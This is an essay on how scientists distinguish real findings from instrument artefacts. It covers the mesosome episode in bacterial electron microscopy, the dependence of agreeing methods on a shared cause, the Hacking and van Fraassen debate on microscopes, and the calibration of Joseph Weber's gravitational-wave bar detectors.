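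In *Notice of some microscopic observations of the blood and animal tissues*, Hodgkin and Lister described the red particles of the blood as discs hollowed on both sides. They found no globules in muscle, only fibres with fine stripes across them. In brain tissue they saw very small particles of irregular shape and size, which they suspected came from breaking up the tissue to look at it.

Under the new lens, the blood particles remained, with a corrected shape, but the beads in muscle disappeared. Many more observers had seen globules, using older lenses. Hodgkin and Lister still had the better case, because opticians knew how an uncorrected lens turns fine detail into round spots, and nobody knew of a way for a corrected lens to turn a row of beads into stripes. Milne-Edwards's own measurements also supported them. He had found globules of the same size in every tissue, which is easier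 to explain as blur from an uncorrected lens than as a real feature of the tissues.

Some anatomists who had corrected lenses continued to describe globules in the 1830s. Some of these globules were probably real structures, either cells or their nuclei.

### A new part of the bacterial cell

Electron microscopes show much finer detail than light microscopes, but their specimens need more preparation. The beam travels through a vacuum, so a wet, living bacterium cannot go into the microscope. In the 1950s microscopists first fixed the cells with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, which held their structures in place. They then replaced the water with resin and cut the hardened block into very thin slices.

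In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw dense "peripheral bodies" in slices of the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. The bodies lay close to the wall that grows across a dividing cell, so Chapman and Hillier guessed that they helped build it. Better fixation later in the decade showed that such bodies were folded membrane, continuous with the membrane around the cell. Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960. Nanninga (2023), one of the microscopists involved, recalls in his memoir *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that Woutera van Iterson, the head of his Amsterdam laboratory, called them chondrioids because she supposed they were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

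Researchers soon proposed important functions for the mesosome. In 1963 François Jacob and his colleagues proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that growth of the membrane pulls the two copies apart before the cell divides. Antoinette Ryter cut *Bacillus subtilis* into series of slices and found mesosomes touching the DNA. In her model, a mesosome split in two and the halves moved apart, each carrying one copy of the DNA. Other researchers suggested roles in secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation. They based most of these suggestions on the location and number of mesosomes, because nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes.

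A second way of viewing cells seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real. In freeze-fracturing, which Hans Moor and his colleagues in Zürich introduced in 1961, the microscopist freezes the cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the metal replica under the microscope. Nanninga used a variant of this method in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (1968) and described mesosomes lying against the DNA. He saw this contact in cells he had fixed with osmium before freezing them.

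### What agreement is worth

Suppose two methods each have a 0.10 probability of showing a structure that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the probability that both err is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

Now suppose that 0.08 of each method's 0.10 chance of error comes from a shared cause, such as a chemical that both use. When that cause operates, both methods err. When it does not, which happens with probability 0.92, each can still err independently with probability *q*. Each method's total must still be 0.10, so 0.08 + 0.92*q* = 0.10, and *q* is about 0.022. The probability that both err is then 0.08 + 0.92*q*², or about 0.0804. That is about 1 in 12, hardly better than the 1 in 10 for a single method.

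| Methods that agree | Chance that all of them err |
|---|---|
| one method | 1 in 10 |
| two independent methods | 1 in 100 |
| two methods with the shared cause | about 1 in 12 |
| five methods with the same shared cause | about 1 in 12.5 |
| two methods with the shared cause and one independent of both | about 1 in 124 |

Three more methods with the shared cause therefore add almost nothing, while one method without it improves the odds tenfold. The effect on belief is similar. Suppose the odds that the structure exists start out even, and each method also misses a real structure with probability 0.10, with the same split between causes. One positive result raises the probability that the structure exists to 0.90. A second raises it to 0.99 if the methods are independent, but only to 0.92 if they have the shared cause.

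In the 1960s, slicing and freeze-fracturing both appeared to show mesosomes in bacteria. The two methods look very different, but their agreement was weak evidence that mesosomes were real, because the cells had been treated with osmium in both cases.

### Leaving out the fixative

Freeze-fracturing does not need a fixative, so a microscopist can take cells from one culture, fix some and freeze the rest directly. When Nanninga compared such cells around 1970, he found many mesosomes in those fixed with osmium and few or none in the others. He thought that mesosomes might be real but too fragile to see unless a chemical stabilised them, or that the chemical might cause the membrane to form them.

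Nanninga could not assume that freeze-fracturing was the better method, because its users had only recently disagreed about what it showed. Moor's group thought that the break ran along the surfaces of a membrane, but in 1966 Daniel Branton argued that it split the membrane down the middle. Nanninga tested this on the bacterial cell membrane, whose existence nobody disputed, by making replicas of both halves of the same broken bacterium. He first matched the halves by laying out photographs of the two replicas on the library floor, about ten square metres for each, and searching until he found one cell on both. He also fractured fixed cells, thawed them and sliced them for ordinary electron microscopy. His results supported Branton.

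Higgins and Daneo-Moore (1974), in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, repeated the comparison quantitatively, using another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*, and a second fixative, glutaraldehyde. For most treatments they examined at least 50 cells that had been cut or broken lengthwise through the middle, and counted how many contained a mesosome.

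| Treatment | How they viewed the cells | Cells with a mesosome |
|---|---|---|
| glutaraldehyde, then osmium | slices | 78% |
| glutaraldehyde | freeze-fracture | 72% |
| osmium | slices | 66–68% |
| osmium | freeze-fracture | 65% |
| no fixative | freeze-fracture | about 5% on average |
| no fixative, warm cells with glycerol | freeze-fracture | 27% |
| no fixative, chilled cells with glycerol | freeze-fracture | 50% |

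The two ways of viewing agree closely on fixed cells. The match for osmium is weaker than it looks, though, because cells fixed with osmium seldom broke cleanly. In most experiments only 8 to 14 per cent of them showed mesosomes, and the 65 per cent figure came from the best fractures.

The large drop occurs when the fixative is left out, but Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that mesosomes were real. They argued that in an unfixed cell the break usually runs straight through a mesosome, which then looks like the rest of the cell's contents. Fixatives and glycerol, in their view, make the break follow the mesosome's surface, which makes it visible. Glycerol is not a fixative, yet it brought mesosomes back in up to half the cells and in roughly the same places.

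They also tested one way a fixative might create mesosomes. If it stopped some of the cell's chemistry before the rest, the membrane might keep growing and fold up. They measured DNA, RNA and protein production and the uptake of glycerol into membranes, and found that both fixatives quickly halted all four.

This ruled out new growth, but a fixative could still rearrange existing membrane. They also reported a weakness in their own explanation. If glycerol and glutaraldehyde change how membranes break, the membrane around the cell should break differently too, but it did not. They had to suppose that mesosomal membrane responds differently from the membrane it is attached to. Cold glycerol is also a chemical treatment, so the glycerol result could mean that a second chemical produces the same artefact.

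One of their earlier experiments had seemed to be evidence that mesosomes were real. When they blocked DNA production before fixing the cells, the mesosomes shrank, and when they blocked protein production but not DNA production, the mesosomes grew. But an artefact can also depend on the state of the cell. According to *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022), researchers accept that fixatives cause mesosomes but still see them more often in bacteria damaged by antibiotics, presumably because a damaged membrane reacts differently to the fixative.

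### How the mesosome lost its place

Nanninga remembers disbelief at conferences, and sometimes open hostility. He ended his 1971 paper by saying only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from fixed cells, which he admits was milder than his real opinion. In the memoir *The Bacterial Nucleoid* (2023), Woldringh, a colleague in the same laboratory, recalls "emotional and unsolvable discussions" about mesosomes there.

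Freeze-fracturing alone could not easily settle the argument, because anyone could say that the fracture had hidden the mesosomes. Settling it required a way to look at unfixed cells without fracturing them. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues froze bacteria with the water still in them and sliced them frozen, without fixing, drying or staining them. They concluded that mesosomes are artefacts that appear in large numbers during osmium fixation.

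The knife damages frozen slices badly, but the damage always lines up with the direction of the cut, so a microscopist can recognise it. Dubochet and his colleagues also gave the cells glucose to protect them from ice, so these cells were not quite untreated either. The images were still sharp enough to show the layers of the cell's envelope down to about 3 nanometres, so large bags of folded membrane should have been easy to see. Neither knife damage nor a fault in how cells break could have hidden them in both the slices and the fractured cells.

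The mesosome's absence from unfixed cells would not have been enough by itself to show that it was an artefact. The nucleoid, the region that contains a bacterium's DNA, is also clear in fixed cells and hard to see in growing cells that are unfixed and unstained. No one concluded that it was an artefact, because genetics and chemistry gave plenty of evidence for the DNA. The mesosome had no such support from outside microscopy. The main role proposed for it had also become doubtful, since by 1972 biologists saw membranes as fluid, and a fluid membrane cannot easily pull DNA apart. *Escherichia coli* also survives without mesosomes like those of *B. subtilis*.

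*Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003) dates the retraction to the late 1970s and early 1980s, about twenty years after Fitz-James chose the name. A few researchers never accepted it. *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2017) still describes mesosomes as structures with several basic functions.

Later work suggests how a fixative could fold a membrane. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) compared ways of preparing cells that contained stacks of extra membrane. Convoluted membranes appeared regularly after chemical fixation and never after rapid freezing under high pressure. The proposed reason is that fixation draws water out of the space a membrane encloses without shortening the membrane, so the membrane crumples. Nobody has shown that mesosomes form in exactly this way, but the process needs no growth,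 so it is consistent with what Higgins and Daneo-Moore measured.

### Agreement or a better method

Philosophers in the 1990s used the mesosome to test robustness, the idea that a result deserves belief when several independent methods produce it. Ian Hacking had made a well-known argument of this kind about dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under both light and electron microscopes.

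Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed to help microscopists choose between conflicting observations of the mesosome. Culp (1994) sets out Rasmussen's case in *Defending Robustness* before answering it. For about 15 years, microscopists took images from a variety of preparations as evidence that the mesosome existed, before deciding that the preparations had produced it. Rasmussen compared the episode to Harry Collins's account of the search for gravitational waves, and saw the experimenter's regress in both. In his book *Picture Control*, he argues more generally that scientists settle matters of fact only by agreeing on standard methods of inquiry.

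Culp replied that microscopists had in effect used robustness to reject the mesosome, or at least could have. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, disagreed with her and doubted that robustness matters much. In his view, microbiologists relied on what he calls reliable process reasoning, in which they first satisfy themselves that a procedure is reliable and then believe its results.

Rasmussen is right that agreement misled people, and simply counting techniques would have kept them believing in the mesosome. But agreement between techniques adds support only when their errors have different causes. Nearly all the early evidence for the mesosome depended on chemical fixation, so it amounted to little more than one method. By this standard, the evidence turned against the mesosome when freeze-fractures and frozen slices, which have different faults, both failed to show it in unfixed cells.

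This favours Culp, but it also supports much of Hudson's account. To count properly, microscopists had to know that a fixative was more likely than a knife or a resin to fold a membrane, and they could learn that only by studying each method. Hudson's account explains the years after 1970 less well. Freeze-fracturing was then the gentlest method available, yet competent people could still reasonably argue that it was missing something. Trust in that one method did not settle the matter until another method that avoided fixatives gave the same result.

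Neither account gives enough weight to the plainest evidence, that Nanninga could make mesosomes appear by adding osmium before freeze-fracturing. This comparison changed only one step, so no one had to decide which of two whole methods was better. It also weakens the parallel with Collins, because both sides accepted that fixation made the difference. They disagreed about whether it revealed mesosomes or created them, and further experiments could address that.

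### Looking for a shared cause

The two episodes suggest several ways to find out whether methods that agree might be wrong together.

- Write out every step of each method, including routine ones, and mark those that they have in common. Higgins and Daneo-Moore fixed some cells for slicing with glutaraldehyde and others with osmium, but then put all of them in osmium overnight.
- Remove a common step and see whether the feature goes away. If it does, add the step to a method that does not normally use it and see whether the feature appears there too.
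- Find a method that avoids the step, even if it is worse in other ways. Frozen slices suffer more damage than slices in resin, but the damage is easy to recognise.
- Try the methods on specimens whose structure people already know, and record whether they make mistakes on the same ones. This is the only way on the list to estimate a figure like the 0.08 in the example.
- Change the specimen and see whether the feature changes with it. A globule that has the same size in muscle and brain probably comes from the lens.
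- Check how people chose the images. If they throw out unclear ones, and the clear ones are those that show the expected feature, two methods can agree because of the selection.

None of these can find a cause that all the available methods share and nobody has thought of. Microscopists now look for the causes they know about. *The Stack* (2013), which reported piles of membrane-covered discs in an Antarctic bacterium, cites mesosomes as a warning. The discs looked like parallel sticks or ovals, depending on the technique and the angle of the slice. The researchers used electron tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image, to establish that these were views of the same structure.

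## Acting on the specimen and imaging patterns of known shape: Hacking against van Fraassen

Microscopists can also check an image by changing or making a specimen so that they know beforehand what the image should show. They can push a needle into one end of a cell and see whether the image shows it entering that end. Or they can make an object with a known pattern, such as lines a set distance apart, and see whether the microscope shows that pattern.

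In the 1980s, the philosophers Ian Hacking and Bas van Fraassen disagreed about how much these checks prove. Hacking thought they gave excellent reason to believe in things too small to see. Van Fraassen thought a person could accept every result and still reasonably decline to believe in such things. Hacking based part of his case on nineteenth-century microscopists, who learned that they had misunderstood how their instrument forms images but kept trusting many of the images.

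### Abbe's theory of the image

The older account treated a microscope as a strong magnifying glass. Light shines through the specimen, some parts absorb more of it than others, and the lenses enlarge the resulting pattern of light and dark. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the instrument maker Carl Zeiss, showed that this account fails for fine detail because light is a wave.

Abbe wanted to know what it takes to see the closely spaced lines on diatoms, tiny algae with glassy shells. He worked out the theory for a simpler object, a grating of regular parallel lines. When light hits a grating, some goes straight through and some leaves at an angle on either side. The first angled beam leaves at an angle whose sine is the wavelength divided by the distance between the lines. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), so this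 beam leaves at 16 degrees if the lines are 2 microns apart and at 33 degrees if they are 1 micron apart.

The lines appear in the image only where the straight and angled beams meet again and interfere, so the lens has to collect both. A lens that takes in light up to 25 degrees from the centre will show the 2-micron lines, but the 1-micron lines will look like plain glass at any magnification. Putting oil between the specimen and the lens shortens the wavelength by about a third. Slanting the light also helps, because the straight beam can then enter at one edge of the lens and an angled beam at the other. Together these methods lower the limit for green light to about 0.2 microns. *Pioneers in Optics* notes that Abbe had calculated that no improvement in the glass or the shape of the lens could remove such a limit.

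The theory met resistance for decades, especially in Britain and America. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking follows the dispute through successive editions of a standard American textbook. According to the 1901 edition, many people still favoured the older account. As late as 1910, English makers who relied on trial and error were building microscopes at least as good as Zeiss's.

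Hacking concludes that people need theory to build a new kind of microscope but not to use one. He adds a later example from the physicist Heinz Post. Users of the field emission microscope first thought its images of molecules were something like shadows. They later learned that diffraction produced the images, but still regarded them as correct.

These episodes show that theory was not the users' main reason for trusting the images, but not that the trust was deserved. Trust in images of larger features often was, because users could dissect a specimen under low magnification and learn what its parts looked like. Trusting finer detail was riskier. If something blocks the first angled beams from a grating but lets the next pair through, the image shows twice as many lines as the grating has. The false lines are sharp and regular, so users can't identify them as false from the image alone.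 The textbook's 1916 edition admitted that experiments of this general kind were striking, but objected that they involved conditions that never arise in ordinary use. That may be fair for most specimens, but users need Abbe's theory to know which conditions are safe. A correct response model mattered most near the limit of resolution, where users had the fewest other checks.

### Nobert's ruled lines

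Microscopists already had a known pattern for testing fine detail. Friedrich Nobert, a German instrument maker, used a diamond to rule bands of parallel lines on thin glass. In 1869, Abbott described plates with thirty bands, each about 1/2000 of an inch wide. The lines were about 2.3 microns apart in the coarsest band and 0.28 microns apart in the finest, so the coarsest should contain five or six lines and the finest about 45. The count matters as well as the visibility, since an observer who found 90 lines in the finest band would know that the microscope was producing false ones.

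Nobert knew the spacing from the settings of his ruling machine but could not check the finest lines by looking at them. Abbott reported that every attempt to resolve those lines had failed. The failures were hard to interpret because the microscopes might have been too weak or Nobert might not have ruled the lines properly.

Later images settled much of this doubt. The Science Museum Group's *Small photograph by Count Castracaire* shows the nineteenth band of a later plate, whose lines are 1/112,000 of an inch (about 0.23 microns) apart, close to Abbe's limit. Nobert also ruled lines only 0.1 microns apart, too close for any ordinary light microscope to resolve. According to the Antiques Trade Gazette's *Why a Nobert slide rules*, he made his plates between 1845 and 1880, and microscopes did not catch up with them until 1966. Nobody could have adjusted the ruling machine to suit the microscope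 during those years, so when the lines finally appeared, they were good evidence that both the machine and the microscope worked.

### Hacking's three arguments

Hacking made his case in a 1981 article and again in the 1983 chapter. He complained that philosophers imagined that microscopists only look, when in practice microscopists learn to see through a microscope by acting on the specimen.

His first argument is about *microinjection*. The microscopist pushes a fine glass needle through the wall of a cell while watching through the microscope. The needle is connected to a plunger large enough to hold, and turning a screw on the plunger makes fluid ooze from the tip. If the needle goes where the microscopist steers it and the fluid comes out when the screw turns, it is much harder to doubt that this part of the cell is where the image shows it.

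Hacking drew another argument from his first experience in a laboratory. A low-power electron microscope shows small dots, called *dense bodies*, in blood platelets. These might have been artefacts of the microscope, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were.

1. Mount slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid whose squares each carry a letter.
2. Photograph them with the electron microscope and pick out slices with distinctive arrangements of dots.
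3. Stain those slices with a fluorescent dye and photograph them again with a fluorescence microscope, which forms its image from light that the dye gives off.
4. Use the letters to find the same piece of the same platelet in both photographs, and compare the dots.

The dots were in exactly the same places, and Skaer knew within five minutes of examining the finished photographs that he had been wrong. The two microscopes rely on almost entirely unrelated physics, and Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern.

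Hacking bases his remaining argument on the grid. Its makers draw a large grid in pen and ink, put a letter in each square, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished grid is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the shapes and letters of the original drawing. Hacking says he knows the image is correct because people made the grid to have that shape, and because a dozen kinds of microscope that use unrelated physical processes all show it. He thinks that anyone who denied this would have to imagine a demon deceiving everyone who used a microscope.

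Hacking did not claim that agreement between microscopes is conclusive. A dark patch on a hot road can look like a puddle from several positions and still be an illusion. He also thought microscopists needed biochemistry to identify what they were looking at.

### What van Fraassen declines to believe

Van Fraassen set out his view, constructive empiricism, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which roughly means that everything they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. A thing is observable, in his sense, if human beings could perceive it without instruments from the right place. Jupiter's moons count, since an astronaut could go and look at them, but blood platelets do not. Van Fraassen does not deny that platelets exist, but he thinks a person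 can use the theory of platelets and design experiments with it while remaining agnostic about their existence.

In a later paper, *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen suggested thinking of a microscope as an engine that creates new things to see, rather than as a window. He compared its images to rainbows and reflections, which are not objects even though cameras can photograph them. Someone who sees a tree reflected in a pond can also look at the tree and check how the two correspond. Nobody can do this with a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, so anyone who calls the microscope's image a picture of one is assuming the correspondence.

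Van Fraassen published his direct answer to Hacking in 1985, and *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (Kusch 2015) sets it out point by point. Van Fraassen offered two explanations for why different microscopes agree. Their makers may have adjusted one until it matched the other, in which case the agreement is no coincidence. Or the images may match because both microscopes received the same input, which does not require either image to resemble that input.

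Neither explanation weakens the case for dense bodies much. Adjusting two microscopes can make them agree on size and contrast, but it can't easily make them agree on where the dots lie in a slice that nobody has photographed before. The appeal to a common input implies most of what Skaer needed to know. If both photographs show seven dots in one part of a platelet and three in another, and the input explains this, then the two parts must differ in some way. So neither microscope made the dots, even if the things in the slice look nothing like dots.

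Skaer's test has a different weakness. Both photographs were of the same slice, so damage from slicing would have appeared in both, much as mesosomes appeared in fixed cells however people viewed them. Hacking's stated conclusion allows for this, because he infers only that the dots are not artefacts of the electron microscope.

### Whether the grid argument is circular

Van Fraassen replied that the grid argument is circular. Hacking trusts the microscope's image because he knows the tiny grid has the same shape as the drawing. But he knows this only if the photographic process preserved the shape, and part of the evidence for that comes from looking at tiny grids through microscopes. Van Fraassen added that Hacking was using inference to the best explanation, which van Fraassen rejects, to conclude that the image is true.

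Hacking's version of the argument is circular, since he says outright that people check the manufacturing process with microscopes. But some of the evidence for the process doesn't depend on microscopes. A drawing 40 centimetres wide is 5 centimetres wide after being halved three times, and anyone can compare the two by eye. It takes about ten halvings to reach 0.4 millimetres. People can therefore confirm that the process preserves shapes at every size they can see, and check a low-power microscope against the naked eye over part of the same range. They still have to assume that neither the process nor the microscope begins to distort shapes just below the smallest size they can see.

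This leaves a gap in the argument but does not make it circular. The gap resembles the one between testing a telescope on ships and using it on Jupiter, and it is fairly small. If the process began to distort the letters, every kind of microscope would have to undo exactly that distortion for the original drawing to reappear. Nobert's plates are stronger evidence than the grid on this point, because a machine set the spacing of his lines and the finest ones could not be seen for most of a century.

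Van Fraassen can still remain agnostic. He holds that people may choose how far their beliefs go beyond their evidence, and he argues only that agnosticism is reasonable, not that Hacking is wrong to believe. Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, calls van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". Kusch also thinks the reply succeeds, but notes that it has not persuaded most readers or Hacking himself. He suggests that people have absorbed the realist view of instruments so thoroughly that it shapes what looking through a microscope feels like.

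The grid is a weak test even for people who believe in microscopic things. Its metal bars and sharp-edged letters are far coarser than the finest detail a good microscope can show. A microscope could pass this test and still misrepresent the pale, crowded structures inside a cell.

### Manipulating things that do not exist

Van Fraassen did not answer the microinjection argument in 1985, but Seager suggests how a constructive empiricist could. He compares working within a theory to entering a virtual reality, and extends the comparison to practical work with instruments. In a virtual laboratory, a person could seem to steer a needle into a cell, turn a screw and watch the fluid come out, even though there is no cell. The hand's movement and the change on the screen are both observable, so an agnostic can accept that the change reliably follows the movement.

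The comparison shows that agnosticism is consistent, but the agreement between what the experimenter does and what the image shows remains just as striking. A programmer has decided what will happen when the needle goes in in a virtual laboratory, whereas nobody decided that Hacking's cell would burst. If the microscope were producing the cell, it would also have to produce suitable responses to actions its makers had never considered.

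Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, raises a more damaging objection, this one to Hacking's wider claim that people should believe in whatever they can use as a tool. Hacking came to this view after hearing about an experiment at Stanford in which physicists sprayed a small metal ball with electrons or positrons to change its charge. "If you can spray them," he wrote, "then they are real."

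Gelfert's counterexample comes from the invention of the transistor in 1947. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to control the current through a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less readily than a metal. One of their metal contacts ended up in the wrong place, and the device began to amplify the current, but with the opposite voltage to the one they had planned. It behaved as though the contact was injecting positively charged particles. They could control the effect reliably, yet the only charged particles moving through the material were electrons. The apparent positive particles were "holes", places where an electron was missing, rather like bubbles in water. Physicists use many other quasi-particles, including excitons, whose spectrum they can measure much as they would an atom's. Gelfert concludes that successfully manipulating something does not show that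 it exists.

This refutes the slogan if "real" means that holes are particles in their own right. It is a weaker objection to using manipulation as a test for artefacts. Gelfert accepts that the causal powers of quasi-particles are real, and attributes them to the electrons acting together. So Bardeen and Brattain were controlling something in the semiconductor, not an artefact of their measuring instruments. Manipulation was good evidence that something there responded in a certain way, but poor evidence of what it was. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, defends Hacking along similar lines, arguing that people can manipulate a thing without a very precise theory of it.

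In microscopy, an artefact can pass a careless version of the test, as mesosomes did when changes to a bacterium's chemistry made them grow or shrink. Microinjection is a better test because it acts on one chosen spot, and the microscopist can say in advance where and when the image should change. Checking the result without using the image, for example by measuring how much fluid had left the needle, would make the test better still.

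The test also cannot be applied to things nobody can reach. Gelfert describes the philosopher Dudley Shapere's objection about gravitational lenses, masses in space that bend the light of objects behind them. Astronomers have good evidence for these lenses but cannot manipulate them, and Hacking was reluctant to say that anyone observes them. Sidzińska reads Hacking as saying that manipulation is sufficient for belief but not necessary, so being unable to manipulate a gravitational lens is no reason to doubt that it exists.

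### What agnosticism changes in the laboratory

In *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), Dellsén argued that van Fraassen's view gives scientists a reason to avoid better microscopes, which would count against it as an account of science. He assumes that a good enough instrument can make new things observable. A theory that was correct about everything observable, and therefore successful by van Fraassen's standard, might be wrong about these new things. It would then become unsuccessful, although the theory itself had not changed. Scientists could therefore protect a successful theory by not building the instrument. Scientists show no sign of worrying about this, and a realist, who wants theories to be true, has no such reason to avoid the instrument. Dellsén admits that he is not sure the problem is genuine.

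Gava (2024), in a reply also called *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, makes two points in van Fraassen's defence. One is that nobody ever knows that a theory is correct about everything observable, so scientists always have reason to keep testing. This is not enough by itself, because scientists can try to protect that correctness without being certain that the theory has it.

Gava's other point is stronger. Suppose a theory of how hornets fly fits everything people can see with the naked eye, but a microscope then produces an image of a hornet's wing that the theory cannot account for. A realist will say the microscope has revealed part of the wing, while van Fraassen will say it has produced a new image. But anyone can see the image, so an empirically adequate theory already had to fit it, and the theory was inadequate before anyone built the microscope. This answers Dellsén's argument about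 instruments, though his argument still has some force in the stranger case he also considers, in which beings with sharper senses join the scientific community.

Gava's answer also means that constructive empiricists have to care about artefacts, because they need theories that predict which features will appear with one microscope or treatment and vanish with another. They can find this out only by making the same comparisons as everyone else. Van Fraassen and Skaer could have run the platelet test together and agreed that the dots did not come from the electron microscope, but they would still have disagreed about whether to believe in dense bodies. However, van Fraassen wrote in 2001 that he would not much mind if people rejected his view of the optical microscope, as long as they accepted it for the electron microscope.

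## Calibrating with artificial signals: Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

Microscopists can test a microscope on lines they have ruled on glass. Physicists who searched for gravitational waves in the 1970s had no equivalent test, because nobody could produce a wave strong enough to detect. They could only give a detector an artificial push of known size in place of a wave and check whether it appeared in the results. Such a substitute, called a surrogate signal, shows how well the detector would respond to a gravitational wave only if a wave affects the detector in much the same way.

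Joseph Weber, an electrical engineer turned physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. Weber and the other experimenters had to judge each other's detectors without a wave that both sides accepted as real. The LIGO observatories made the first detection on 14 September 2015, according to the astronomer Virginia Trimble.

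### Weber's aluminium bars

A gravitational wave is a travelling disturbance in the geometry of space and time. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that matter gives off such waves when it accelerates violently and unevenly. As a wave passes, the distance between two nearby objects grows and shrinks, but only very slightly, because gravity is so weak. According to Logan's March 1973 progress report, *Gravitational waves*, a hydrogen atom held together by gravity alone would have a radius of ten trillion light years.

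Weber's detectors were solid aluminium cylinders about 1.5 metres long, each weighing about 1.5 tons, which he hung on wires in a vacuum. A gravitational wave with a frequency near 1660 cycles a second would make a cylinder vibrate, and the vibration would continue after the wave had passed. Crystals fixed around the cylinder's middle turned the vibration into an electrical signal.

The random motion of atoms in a bar at room temperature constantly moves its ends by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Weber had to find waves as small changes in this vibration. Physicists write the vibration's average energy as *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant, but they often leave out *k* and give energies in kelvins. Room temperature is about 300 K, so a pulse of 600 K carries twice the bar's average thermal energy.

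### Coincidences and time-shifted records

With a single bar, Weber couldn't tell a gravitational wave from a passing lorry. He therefore put one bar in Maryland and another at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when both signals jumped at once. A gravitational wave would cover that distance in about 3 milliseconds. Random jumps sometimes coincide too, so he needed to know how many coincidences to expect by chance.

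*New Gravitational Radiation Experiments* (Weber, Lee and colleagues, 1973) describes how the team measured the number of coincidences between two bars that occurred by chance. A computer divided each bar's record into intervals of a tenth of a second, listed the intervals in which the signal crossed a threshold, and counted those that appeared on both lists. It then delayed one list by up to 90 seconds and counted again, repeating this for different delays. A gravitational wave can't disturb one bar a minute after the other, so the matches counted after such a delay must be due to chance.

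Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. They had set the threshold to give about 4,000 crossings a day in each bar, and a day contains 864,000 intervals, so chance should produce 4,000 × 4,000 / 864,000 coincidences a day, or about 18.5. Over their run of 20.8 days, that makes 385. The delayed lists gave an average of 392, and without a delay there were 139 more. In a longer run of 27.5 days, they counted 731 coincidences against 538 expected by chance. They put this excess at 7 standard deviations, or seven times the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

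This comparison is a very good null test because it needs no theory of gravitational waves or of the noise. Shifting one record in time relative to the other leaves any faults in either record unchanged. One well-known experimenter, who also admired the rival detectors, called the peak at zero delay "very convincing" in *No gravity-wave confirmation by the new experiments*, an October 1973 news report in Physics Today.

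But the excess shows only that something connected the two records at the same moment. Weber checked for earthquakes, electrical storms, surges in the power grid and television broadcasts. Critics also worried because the Argonne data travelled to Maryland by telephone line and one machine there recorded both signals. Weber's group switched to separate recorders and then disconnected the line, and the excess remained. A fault in the analysis could still have connected the records.

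### A galaxy losing too much mass

Logan counts 17 coincidences in Weber's 1969 announcement, while the American Physical Society's retrospective *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* gives about two dozen in 81 days. The retrospective adds that Weber did not define his threshold precisely or consistently. In 1970 he reported 311 coincidences over seven months, which were more frequent when the bars were well placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy.

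The pattern followed the stars rather than the Sun, which was evidence against most causes on Earth. However, gravitational waves pass through the Earth almost unhindered, so the bars should have shown two peaks a day, twelve hours apart. Weber's data from February to July 1969 had a peak at one of the expected times and a low point at the other. An overlapping set from May to December had both peaks. In later reports he added the two halves of the day together, which made it impossible to see whether both peaks were there.

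The theoretical objection was that Weber's signals implied too much energy. Weber estimated that if the source was at the centre of the galaxy and radiated equally in all directions, it was turning 1,000 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves every year. Theorists had calculated that a steady loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have effects that astronomers did not see. James Levine and Richard Garwin, physicists at IBM, wrote that at the rate Weber's events implied, much of the galaxy's mass would disappear in 100 million years, but the galaxy was about 10 billion years old (Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*).

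The estimate depends on assumptions about the source, which could have been closer, short-lived or aimed at the Earth. Weber also suggested that the bars were more sensitive than anyone thought, because a weak wave might release energy stored in the metal. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin 2010) describes how Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this idea. For two months they gave their detector pulses that would be too small to detect without such a release, and it detected none. They also gave it trains of five larger pulses. If the first pulses had used up the stored energy, the last should have looked smaller, but it did not.

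The energy objection was a good reason to think Weber's claim improbable beforehand and to repeat the experiment. On its own, it would have been a weak basis for rejecting the detectors, because that would have meant judging them by whether they gave the expected answer.

### The searches that found nothing

Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, points out that an experiment may fail to detect something either because it isn't there or because the apparatus and analysis can't detect it. Levine and Garwin designed their experiment with this problem in mind. Their first bar weighed 118 kilograms, less than a tenth as much as Weber's, and they measured its vibration every 24 milliseconds. In nine days they recorded at most one jump larger than 537 K. When they gave the bar calibration pulses of 600 K, they detected 60 per cent of them above that threshold (Levine and Garwin (1973),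 in *Absence of Gravity-Wave Signals in a Bar at 1695 Hz*).

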